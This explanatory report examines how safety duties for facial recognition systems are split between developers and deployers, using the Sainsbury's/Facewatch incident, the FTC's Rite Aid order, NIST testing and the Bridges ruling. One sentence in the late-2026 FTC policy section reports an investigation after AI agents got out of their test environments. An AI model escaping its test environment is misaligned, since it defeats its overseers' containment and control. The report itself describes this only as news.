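# Splitting safety duties between AI developers and the businesses that deploy them

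## Who is the developer, who is the deployer, and what is there to divide?

One organisation often develops an artificial intelligence (AI) system and another uses it. A software company trains a facial recognition program, for example, and a supermarket chain or a police force buys it and uses it on the public. If shop staff then throw out the wrong customer, either organisation might have been able to prevent it, and somebody has to decide which of them should have. Lawmakers now face the same question over large language models, the text-generating systems that a few companies build and many businesses use. Facial recognition has been in use for longer. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid was using it by 2012, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. The national database that British police forces share gained a face search in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary*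 (2025) of an accuracy test.

### One alert, step by step

In early 2026, two managers and a security guard at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London surrounded a shopper, Warren Rajah, and escorted him out. The store's facial recognition system had flagged somebody else, according to Jacob Paul's report for the broadcaster LBC, *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*. The system comes from Facewatch, a British company. Its privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, which was in use by April 2025, describes the route an alert takes.

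The matching software arrives in the shop finished. Its developers trained it on large sets of face photographs, and the shop has no say over which photographs they chose or how the algorithm works. From there on the shop and the supplier share the job. The shop's camera films everyone who comes in, although Facewatch allows only equipment that it has tested. The pictures travel to Facewatch's server, where the software compares each face with a database of "subjects of interest", people whom shops suspect of crime. Shop staff propose the entries and attach a witness statement, and Facewatch reviews each one before accepting it. When the software finds a likely match, a second program, which Facewatch rents from Amazon, checks the result. Facewatch passes the alert on if the similarity reaches 99% or if one of its analysts judges the faces to be the same. (Elsewhere in the notice the company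 states that a trained employee checks every alert, so it is hard to know how often a person at Facewatch looks.)

An employee in the shop then receives the image, the similarity percentage, earlier pictures of the listed person and the type of offence. The employee can click "no match" or follow the shop's procedure for a confirmed match. In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Fraser Sampson, a Facewatch director and former UK biometrics commissioner, stresses that shop staff decide whether to remove anyone, "using their own policies and procedures".

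In Rajah's case, staff made the mistake in the aisle. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), one of them looked back and forth between a phone and Rajah's face before nodding to her colleagues. She made the comparison that the procedure calls for, but made it badly. Sainsbury's told the trade magazine Asian Trader that the system had detected a real offender entering the store and that staff had approached the wrong man.

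Other buyers do more of the work themselves. Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of over 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, uses facial recognition software from an Australian firm, Vix Vizion. According to its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), staff in each store that uses the system build that store's watchlist, the set of face images that the system compares each new face with. Foodstuffs and the stores also chose the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. They raised it from 90% to 93% after an outside evaluator and the privacy regulator each recommended an increase. Vix Vizion sees personal data only for support and maintenance.

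The British police arrangement involves more parties. A private company, Cognitec, makes the algorithm that searches the national database, the Home Office (the interior ministry) buys it, and police forces across the country use it. A chief constable sets the threshold for all the forces, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police* pages.

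| What someone controls | Sainsbury's and Facewatch | Foodstuffs and Vix Vizion | Police national database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and algorithm | Facewatch and Amazon | Vix Vizion | Cognitec |
| Match threshold | Facewatch | Foodstuffs and its stores | A chief constable, for all forces |
| Watchlist images | Shop staff propose, Facewatch accepts | Staff of each store | Police, from custody photographs |
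| Cameras | The shop, using equipment Facewatch approves | Each store | Whoever happened to film the suspect |
| Response to a match | Shop staff | Two trained store staff | A trained operator, then an investigator |

### Developers, deployers and firms in between

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system or model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation, such as a shop chain or a police force, that uses the system in its own work. EU law calls the developer a "provider", and buyers usually say "vendor".

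With newer kinds of AI, there is often another firm between the company that trains the model and the business that deploys it. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. A downstream developer is a firm that builds a product on another firm's model. It might turn a language model into a tool that sorts job applications and sell the tool to employers. The employers are then the deployers, and they may have no dealings with the company that trained the model.

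One organisation can hold two of these roles. Facewatch supplies software, but it also runs the database of suspects, which supermarkets do themselves in New Zealand. Because it uses Amazon's program, it is also partly a downstream developer. Facewatch tells prospective customers that they need not worry about "processing the facial recognition data", yet its terms also make the shop a data controller, a party legally responsible for personal data, whenever the shop enters or uses information. A company that trains a language model and offers it directly to the public as a chatbot is both developer and deployer, with no business customer to share the duties. It is therefore more useful to know which steps a firm controls than whether it is called a developer or a deployer.

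### How a face becomes an alert

The software finds a face in a picture and measures it, which produces a list of numbers called a template. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) also calls it a "feature vector". Two photographs of the same person should produce nearly the same numbers. The software compares two templates by computing a similarity score, and it reports a match if the score reaches the threshold. A phone makes one such comparison when it checks its owner's face, but a shop system compares each person who walks in with every entry on the watchlist, so it has many more chances to be wrong.

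Each developer scores facial recognition matches on its own scale, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the match is right. According to Biometric Update, London's Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.64 and Essex Police has used 55. But the two forces have used different companies' software, so the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which force is stricter.

The threshold governs two errors at once. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US standards institute, describes how its researchers measure them. They score a great many pairs of images, some showing one person twice and others showing two different people. For a threshold *t*:

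- false match rate = the share of different-person pairs that score *t* or higher;
- miss rate = the share of same-person pairs that score below *t*.

If *t* goes from 60 to 70, two strangers who score 65 no longer trigger a match, but neither does a listed shoplifter who scores 66 because he kept his head down. Raising *t* can never increase the false match rate or reduce the miss rate. One setting could avoid both errors only if the scores for strangers and the scores for true matches did not overlap, and bad light and lookalikes make them overlap.

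The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested software from the developer Corsight for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video of 401 actors, extras and police cadets walking past police cameras among ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 55, with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the software recognised listed people 89% of the time and raised a false alert on about one in 5,700 passes by people not on the list. False alerts disappeared at thresholds of 61 and above, but at 50 they exceeded one in 1,000 for the worst-affected demographic group. With 1,800 images on the watchlist instead of 18,000, the laboratory estimates a false alert rate of one in 57,000. A deployer that keeps adding faces to its watchlist therefore raises its false alert rate, even if the software stays the same.

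A deployer can change a system's results substantially with a single setting. In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that facial recognition searches of the national database produced more wrong suggestions for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Their national council raised the match threshold, and searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The percentages do not separate true matches lost from false ones avoided, so it is unclear from them whether the reversal caught more criminals. Innovatrics, a developer, explains the same trade-off to customers on the *Accuracy* page of its manual and tells them that the right threshold depends on their use case.

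### Three ways to reach the wrong person

A false positive is a reported match between images of two different people. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, took the Metropolitan Police to court after its cameras wrongly identified him. According to Wilding and Boffey, he says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

A wrong approach happens when staff or police act against the wrong person, whether the software or a human made the mistake. A false positive does not always lead to a wrong approach, because an employee may compare the two faces and dismiss the alert. A wrong approach can also happen when the alert is correct. In Rajah's case, the alert was apparently sound, but staff mistakenly approached the wrong customer.

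Software can also correctly match a face to an entry that should never have existed. In April 2025 staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. CCTV confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, according to SmarterArticles. Some false entries may be deliberate. A former security guard at a shop with Facewatch cameras told the Guardian that he knew of 10 to 15 malicious listings. Biometric Update reported this allegation alongside Sampson's reply that the system's design prevents misuse. The figure is one man's recollection, and nobody has counted such listings across the shops.

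A higher threshold might have spared Thompson. It would have done nothing for Rajah or Long, and neither would a better algorithm.

### The four duties

Testing means measuring how often a system errs before anyone relies on it. The tester needs access to the software, images of people whose identities are known, and the conditions of actual use. In the National Physical Laboratory evaluation, the recognition rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than the one between demographic groups. A developer cannot know the light at a particular shop door. The shop can, but it seldom has 401 volunteers to test the software on, as that evaluation did.

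Monitoring means recording how the system performs once it is running, and being able to change or stop it. This requires knowing the outcome of every alert, which only people on the spot can see. It also requires enough alerts to reveal a pattern, which a single shop may not have but a supplier with many customers does. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days so its analysts can check them for accuracy. Such a check would probably have passed the alert in Rajah's case, because the faces did match. At Foodstuffs North Island, the system emails head office a record of each alert, without the face image, for audit, and stores review their watchlist entries every quarter.

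To handle false positives, someone must see the customer clearly before any confrontation and be free to do nothing. After a confrontation, someone must investigate, correct the record and answer the person accused. Different organisations may be equipped to do each. In Rajah's case, Sainsbury's had the staff and the shop floor, Facewatch had the database, and the store staff referred Rajah to Facewatch. People whom a shop has wrongly listed need the same remedy, even though the system has not produced a false positive.

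Training staff requires knowledge of how the software fails, which the developer is best placed to have, and authority over employees, which the employer has. Foodstuffs North Island gives staff access to the system only after they finish their training. Its stores may also use contract guards from outside firms, so some of the people who respond to an alert may not work for the deployer. Sainsbury's provided additional training after Rajah's removal, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026).

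### Rules, liability and contracts

A legislature or regulator can assign these duties before anyone is injured. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled on the South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which it had licensed from a supplier. English law already required public bodies to consider the risk of discrimination. The law firm Gowling WLG's *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020) explains that the court found a breach because the force had not satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. No evidence showed that the software was biased. Lawyers call a duty non-delegable when its holder must ensure it is fulfilled and cannot meet it by relying on a supplier.

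Under liability law, an injured person sues after the harm has happened, and a court decides who was at fault and who pays. Lawmakers don't have to predict every failure, and both companies have a reason to take care if they expect claims. But the claimant has to find out what went wrong, and a shopper in Rajah's position cannot see the alert log or the staff instructions. The harm may also be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, since an ejected customer has mostly suffered embarrassment and lost their shopping.

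Developers and deployers divide the work between themselves by contract. Facewatch has shops sign an information sharing agreement that sets out each side's responsibilities, and requires their staff to follow its terms of use and user training. Contracts can be far more detailed than statutes, and the parties know their own systems, but the terms also reflect bargaining power. The FTC, which brought its case against Rite Aid, said the retailer's first vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Shoppers neither sign these contracts nor take part in negotiating them.

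The three methods overlap, and a contract can make a legal rule easier or harder to obey. A police force that must check its software for bias needs the supplier to hand over test results or let someone else run the tests. If the force signs a licence that requires neither, it must still check for bias but has no way to do so.

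## What did the Rite Aid case require of the retailer?

Rite Aid had bought facial recognition on terms like those, and it never asked to see a test. In December 2023 the FTC sued Rite Aid in federal court in Pennsylvania, and the two sides announced a settlement at the same time. In its 38-page complaint, the FTC (2023) blamed the retailer for failures in testing, monitoring, training and the handling of false positives. Rite Aid disputes the FTC's account, and no court has tried the claims.

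### How the system ran in the stores

According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two vendors supplied the technology, one after the other. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the press. About 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores.

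Store security staff added people to the watchlist. Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were stills from security cameras or photos taken on employees' phones, and a few were photos of a driver's licence or a video monitor. Rite Aid generally kept entries indefinitely. It also compared shoppers in one city with entries from stores on the other side of the country, whereas each Foodstuffs store in New Zealand has its own watchlist. A longer watchlist means more false alerts, as the National Physical Laboratory's estimates showed.

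When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify," which meant walking up to the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused. Rite Aid chose the match threshold in consultation with its vendors. The alerts generally left out the similarity score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from one that had barely reached the threshold.

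The results were sometimes absurd. In one five-day period, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single image in more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees asked some of the shoppers who triggered these alerts to leave. Staff in the Bronx added another image in May 2020, and by July it had triggered over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. More than 99% of the Bronx image's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

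The FTC also counted over 5,000 alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had created the entry. In over 2,000 cases, alerts for the same entry were so close in time and so far apart in distance that one person could hardly have caused them all. These figures include only the errors that distance reveals, not a false alert a few streets from the original theft, so they don't give an error rate. Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to work out how many other alerts were false.

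### The alleged failures, duty by duty

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid asked its first vendor for no information about accuracy tests. The chain ran a pilot in a few stores before expanding, but did not measure how often the system was wrong. When it changed vendors, after years of false alerts, it again sought no test results. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had failed to "test, assess, measure, document, or inquire". Because that list includes inquiring, the agency did not insist that the chain run its own tests, and asking for someone else's results would have partly met the requirement.

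Neither the developer nor the retailer could have fulfilled the monitoring duty alone, because the developer could provide a way to record the outcome of each alert, but only the retailer could make employees use it. The first vendor's product could not record what happened after an alert, and Rite Aid set up no procedure of its own. The second vendor's product let employees mark an alert as a bad match or note that they had asked someone to leave. Rite Aid's policy required them to do so for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they skipped about two thirds of alerts, and Rite Aid did not enforce the policy.

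To catch false positives, Rite Aid told employees to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and employees recorded thousands of occasions when they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry. Rite Aid did not require employees to check identification, and it did not remove entries that kept producing bad matches, such as the Bronx image.

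Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company had no record that employees had received it. The materials mostly explained how to navigate the app and add people to the watchlist. They mentioned false positives briefly or not at all, and no employee learned how to compare two faces. Some employees used the system without authorisation or training. Even when an alert came with instructions only to observe the person or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing.

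Two further allegations concern earlier decisions by Rite Aid. The first is that the company wrote sensible standards for the lighting, angle and expression in watchlist images, then regularly ignored them. One executive told a vendor that an image uploaded that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The instruction attached to the image was to contact the police. The second allegation is that Rite Aid never considered how a false positive would affect a shopper. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

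The FTC said Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers were especially likely to be harmed. Its evidence is indirect. Low-scoring alerts, which were more often wrong, were more common in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for watchlist entries with typically female names. This doesn't establish the false positive rate for each group, which would have required a test, but Rite Aid could have looked at the existing scores.

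### Why the vendor's disclaimer did not help

In its contract, the first vendor said it made no promise about the accuracy or reliability of its facial recognition and accepted no responsibility for misidentification. Some of its alerts also carried a notice that the information came "as is" and that the user bore the entire risk. The second vendor's alerts labeled each match "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

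These notices would have made it very hard for Rite Aid to argue that it had relied on specialists, because the specialists had told it in writing not to rely on them. The FTC placed the contract clause in the part of its complaint about failure to test, using it as evidence of what Rite Aid knew. In its guidance to other businesses, the FTC said that Rite Aid had deployed the technology "despite the vendor's express statement". A retailer that reads such a clause learns that nobody has vouched for the product, and can then test it, ask for evidence or buy something else.

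Another, simpler reason is that the FTC was suing over harm to shoppers, who were not party to the contract. Whether a disclaimer should decide which company finally pays is a question for liability law.

The FTC's second charge also concerned suppliers. A 2010 order, which settled an earlier FTC case over data security, required Rite Aid to choose suppliers that could protect personal information and to bind them by contract to do so. Rite Aid had a written procedure for questioning vendors about security, but the FTC alleged that the company often ignored it, vetting suppliers by telephone and keeping no proper record. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid did not even ask either facial recognition vendor for evidence that its product worked.

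### The test for an unfair practice

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the agency's founding statute, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairness. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

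The evidence of injury is the strongest part of the case. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of their children or employers, and turned them away before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. In another store, they called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

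The FTC's complaint offers little argument on the second condition, but the facts show clearly enough that it was met. Shoppers did not know that the system existed, so they could not avoid it by choosing another pharmacy. People who had never stolen anything also had no way to prevent the system from misidentifying them as thieves.

The FTC dealt with the third condition in one sentence and gave no figures for thefts prevented or money saved. At a trial Rite Aid would surely have contested this point, since shoplifting is costly and facial recognition may deter it. But the FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable steps to limit the harm from false positives, not of using it at all. Seen that way, the only benefit to weigh against the injuries is what the company saved by skipping tests, records and training, which is a much weaker defence.

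The same wording limits what the FTC asked of retailers. A shop that tested its system, trained its staff and tracked its errors would still have some false positives, and the case does not suggest that each one would be unlawful. The FTC set no maximum error rate. The FTC also had to point to actual or likely injury, which is more than the Court of Appeal in London had needed to rule against the South Wales Police.

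### What the order demands

A federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued a matching order on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online store for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had collected for its facial recognition system, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to identify the outside companies that had received such material, send them the complaint and the order, and instruct them to delete the material.

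Ben Winters, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, welcomed this last remedy. In *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, Winters (2024) explains that a company should not keep profiting from software it built with illegally obtained data. The FTC's announcement does not mention a fine or compensation for shoppers.

Most of the order sets out what Rite Aid must do if it uses such technology again. The rules cover facial recognition once the ban ends, and they apply immediately to other biometric surveillance, such as voice or gait recognition.

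| Duty | What Rite Aid must do under the order |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test before use and every 12 months, on consenting people, in conditions that closely match the real ones; measure how errors vary by race, sex, age and disability |
| Monitoring | Record any finding that an alert was wrong and what staff did about it; review the watchlist monthly and remove images linked to two or more wrong alerts |
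| False positives | Notify people in writing when it lists them or acts against them, with exceptions for safety; acknowledge a complaint within 7 days and answer it within a further 30 |
| Training | Train operators at least once a year to judge matches and image quality and to recognise their own biases; withdraw access from operators who put shoppers at greater risk |

Rite Aid must also have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that a system's results are likely to be accurate before it uses the system. It must shut the system down if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm shoppers and it cannot promptly fix the problem.

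One clause of the order requires Rite Aid to make its suppliers agree by contract to follow the order and to hand over everything it needs for a yearly risk assessment. That assessment covers how the developer trained the algorithm, where the training images came from, and whether the people in them resemble Rite Aid's customers. No retailer could answer those questions alone, because a buyer has no right to see inside the product it must check. If a vendor refuses to answer them, Rite Aid cannot use its product. The FTC left the duty with the deployer and used the deployer's purchasing power to get information from the developer. This might work for a national chain, but vendors would probably refuse the same demands from a small shop.

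### How far the case reaches

Rite Aid agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations. No judge weighed the evidence, heard from the vendors or decided whether the practices were unfair, and the order binds Rite Aid and its successors but no other retailer. Winters calls it a warning to other companies, and the FTC also urges businesses in its guidance to test and monitor their systems. Both are good evidence of what the agency would allege in a future case, though a court might require less.

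In a statement on the day of the settlement, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC described the 130 or so stores in the five-day episode as a majority of those using the technology, so the system was then running in fewer than 300 stores, which was indeed a small part of a large national chain. But the programme lasted eight years and continued after a change of vendor, so it is hard to call it a pilot. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

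The FTC neither sued nor named the vendors. The easiest way to bring a case against a developer is to show that it made false claims about its product, as the FTC later accused IntelliVision and Evolv of doing. Rite Aid's vendors had claimed almost nothing, which is at least as likely to explain the FTC's decision as a belief that they were blameless. The disclaimer that the FTC held against Rite Aid may therefore have protected the vendor, which is unhelpful if the aim is to encourage developers to test their products and publish the results.

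Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy in October 2023 and was still in bankruptcy when the FTC sued. It emerged in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, when the ban on facial recognition had more than three years left. The order's rules on testing, records and training never applied to a facial recognition system in a working Rite Aid store, so nobody knows what they would have cost or how many false positives they would have prevented.

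### FTC policy in late 2026

The FTC has since changed its leadership and some of its views. Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, was not a commissioner when the agency voted 3–0 to sue Rite Aid. In 2024 he dissented from an order against Rytr, the developer of an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC should not punish a developer because others might misuse a general tool. Under Ferguson, the FTC had cancelled the Rytr order by the end of 2025, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

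The Rite Aid case would probably withstand Ferguson's objection because the FTC described injuries that had already happened and sued the company whose employees had caused them.

In a September 2026 speech, Ferguson said companies are responsible for what their AI agents do. These are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reported the same message. Ferguson wants the FTC to enforce existing law before Congress considers new laws. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", from which Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits. This is a columnist's reading of a speech, and the FTC has not made it a rule.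 Rite Aid would have done badly by that standard because it recorded no outcome for two thirds of its alerts.

Developers can also face FTC scrutiny when they run the agents themselves. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after agents got out of their test environments. It plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

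A separate FTC proposal could make it riskier for companies to correct a model's results. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). The concern is with undisclosed changes, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government should not become the arbiter of truth (*EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The proposal seems to pose little threat to a retailer that reduces false matches among Black shoppers, because that correction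 makes its system more accurate. The risk would be greater for a company that adjusted a hiring model's scores to satisfy a state discrimination law without disclosing the change.

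## Who should test a system before it is used?

The FTC faulted Rite Aid for never asking its vendors for test results. Rite Aid could have learned from those results how well the software compared photographs, but not how many innocent shoppers in the Bronx would trigger an alert. That number also depended on Rite Aid's cameras, its blurry watchlist images and the people who came into its stores. A buyer needs both kinds of information, which come from different tests.

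An algorithm test runs the software on a fixed set of photographs of people whose identities the tester knows. The developer or a laboratory can run it once, and the result is useful to every customer with the same version. An on-site test runs the installed system where the deployer will use it, with that site's cameras, lighting, watchlist, threshold and passers-by. Only the deployer, or someone the deployer lets in, can run this test.

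Patrick Grother (2026) of NIST, in the slides *Face Recognition*, divides a face recognition system into the scene, the camera, the algorithm, the candidates the algorithm returns and the human review. An algorithm test covers only the middle of that chain. Grother also warns "buyer beware", because algorithms still vary in accuracy between products despite the vast effort researchers have put into them.

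### What NIST measures

NIST runs the best-known algorithm tests, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Any developer in the world can submit software for free. NIST runs the software on images that it keeps from developers, so nobody can train a product on them. It records each product's scores without examining how it works, so developers keep their trade secrets. NIST then publishes the results for each named version.

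The evaluation includes searches of one face against many, which is what shops and police forces do. NIST runs these searches in two ways. In "identification", the software returns only entries that score above a threshold, as a shop's system does when it sends an alert. In "investigation", it returns a fixed number of candidates, best match first, however low they score, and a person reviews them. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, an investigation search still returns a full list of strangers. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%, and the reviewer has to reject every candidate.

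The leading face recognition products do very well. In NIST's July 2024 results, the Japanese developer NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that gave a false positive in one of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In his 2026 slides, Grother describes adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for several later photographs of him, including one from 2014 with his head turned 90 degrees. The French developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top performance in the latest one-to-many benchmark.

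Buyers should look closely at such announcements. In August 2025 another developer, ROC, advertised first place among American companies. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reported that ROC had the lowest miss rate among Western developers in investigation mode. That mode has no threshold, so the ranking doesn't measure how often a shop would get false alerts.

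The version matters too, because a vendor's excellent NIST score is of little use to a shop if the vendor installs an older product. Grother compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two from 2014, one of them NEC's, failed to match them. He lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that let buyers update.

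NIST also measures whether an algorithm makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST researchers compare high-quality frontal portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matches about one pair in 33,000 overall, then publish the rate for each group and the ratio between the worst and the best. NIST last updated these tables in March 2025.

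The causes it gives suggest who should fix each problem. Unequal false matches appear even in perfect photographs, and can arise when the developer trains the software on too few faces from one group. Unequal misses depend heavily on photography, and a deployer can cause them by lighting dark-skinned people poorly or setting the camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. A laboratory test can detect faults in the algorithm, but someone has to check the camera and lighting at the shop's entrance.

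Even a good demographic test leaves the buyer some arithmetic to do. Suppose the software compares a shopper separately with *N* people on the watchlist who share her sex, age group and region of birth, and each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With a false match rate (*p*) of 0.00003 and a watchlist of 1,000 people (*N*), a shopper who is not on the list has a 3% chance of being falsely matched. For a group with ten times that false match rate, the chance is 26%. A real shop would choose a stricter threshold, but the calculation shows why the make-up of the watchlist matters as well as its length. If hardly anyone on the list resembles the shopper, a false match is fairly unlikely even with a biased algorithm. NIST warns that some algorithms do not search the way this calculation assumes and need separate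 one-to-many tests. In one example from Grother's slides, a threshold set to give one false positive in 500 searches gave about one in 16 searches for East Asian women.

### What a laboratory leaves out

The photographs in these tests are usually better than those from a shop's cameras. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Shoppers entering a supermarket don't pose for the camera above the door. Grother says software works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution, and his most confident statements about accuracy cover only images within that range.

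Grother shows that poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. When he compared very small images, the software gave high scores to pairs of different people, and a turned head raised both kinds of error. This may partly explain why some of Rite Aid's poor watchlist images set off so many alerts. The chain could not have learned about the problem with those images from a certificate for the algorithm.

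NIST has tested software on video of people who are not cooperating, most recently in 2024. Those conditions are closer to a shop's, but NIST cannot test a camera it has never seen. Grother says the benchmarks are neither a certification nor a procurement process. The National Physical Laboratory's trial of Corsight's software among ordinary crowds came closer to real use.

### What the law asked of South Wales Police

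In December 2017 the South Wales Police parked a van with facial recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in the city, was nearby. He was near the cameras again the following March, when the force used them outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and nobody stopped him. With the support of the campaign group Liberty, he challenged the whole scheme in court.

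South Wales Police used NEC's facial recognition software, NeoFace Watch, in what the force called a trial. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020) records about 50 uses at public events, during which the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The third successful ground concerned testing of the software.

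Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Parliament created the original version of this duty after the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which found institutional racism in the police. The duty concerns process, so an authority can comply and still make a decision that turns out badly. The authority must consider the effects of a policy before adopting it and keep doing so afterwards, and it must obtain any information it needs to do this. The judges accepted that this means taking reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible".

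The lower court had said that Bridges's complaint had "an air of unreality" because nobody had shown that NeoFace Watch was biased, and an officer checked every match before anyone approached a member of the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed and rejected each of the force's defences.

The judges held that the officer's check did not answer Bridges's complaint, because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers. English judges have to warn juries about this risk. In any case, his complaint was that the force had not found out whether its software might be biased, and it would not learn that by checking individual matches.

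The force also had a review of 290 alerts by Dominic Edgell, a police constable, who concluded that he had seen no bias. Of those alerts, 208 were false. Among alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, and a number of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. White north Europeans accounted for 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones.

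He could not have known, because he did not know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not white north Europeans. If they made up 1.5% of the crowd, they triggered false alerts at about the same rate as everyone else. If they made up 0.3%, they were about five times as likely as others to trigger one. The force could not work out which was true because, to protect privacy, it immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match. A test on consenting volunteers avoids this problem, since the tester knows who they are and how often each one passed the camera. The FTC later required such tests in its Rite Aid order.

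The only remaining assurance came from the manufacturer. Paul Roberts, a manager in the NEC group, stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities. He would not release the data's exact make-up, size or sources because NEC considered them commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued.

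The judges declined to choose between the two experts. They thought NEC's refusal might be understandable, but said it did not enable a public authority to fulfil "its own, non-delegable, duty". The force therefore could not use its supplier's confidentiality as an excuse, much as Rite Aid could not rely on its vendor's disclaimer.

The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was "no clear evidence" of racial or sex bias in the software. The judges thought the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by treating the lack of evidence as a defence, when the duty was meant to make the force look for evidence.

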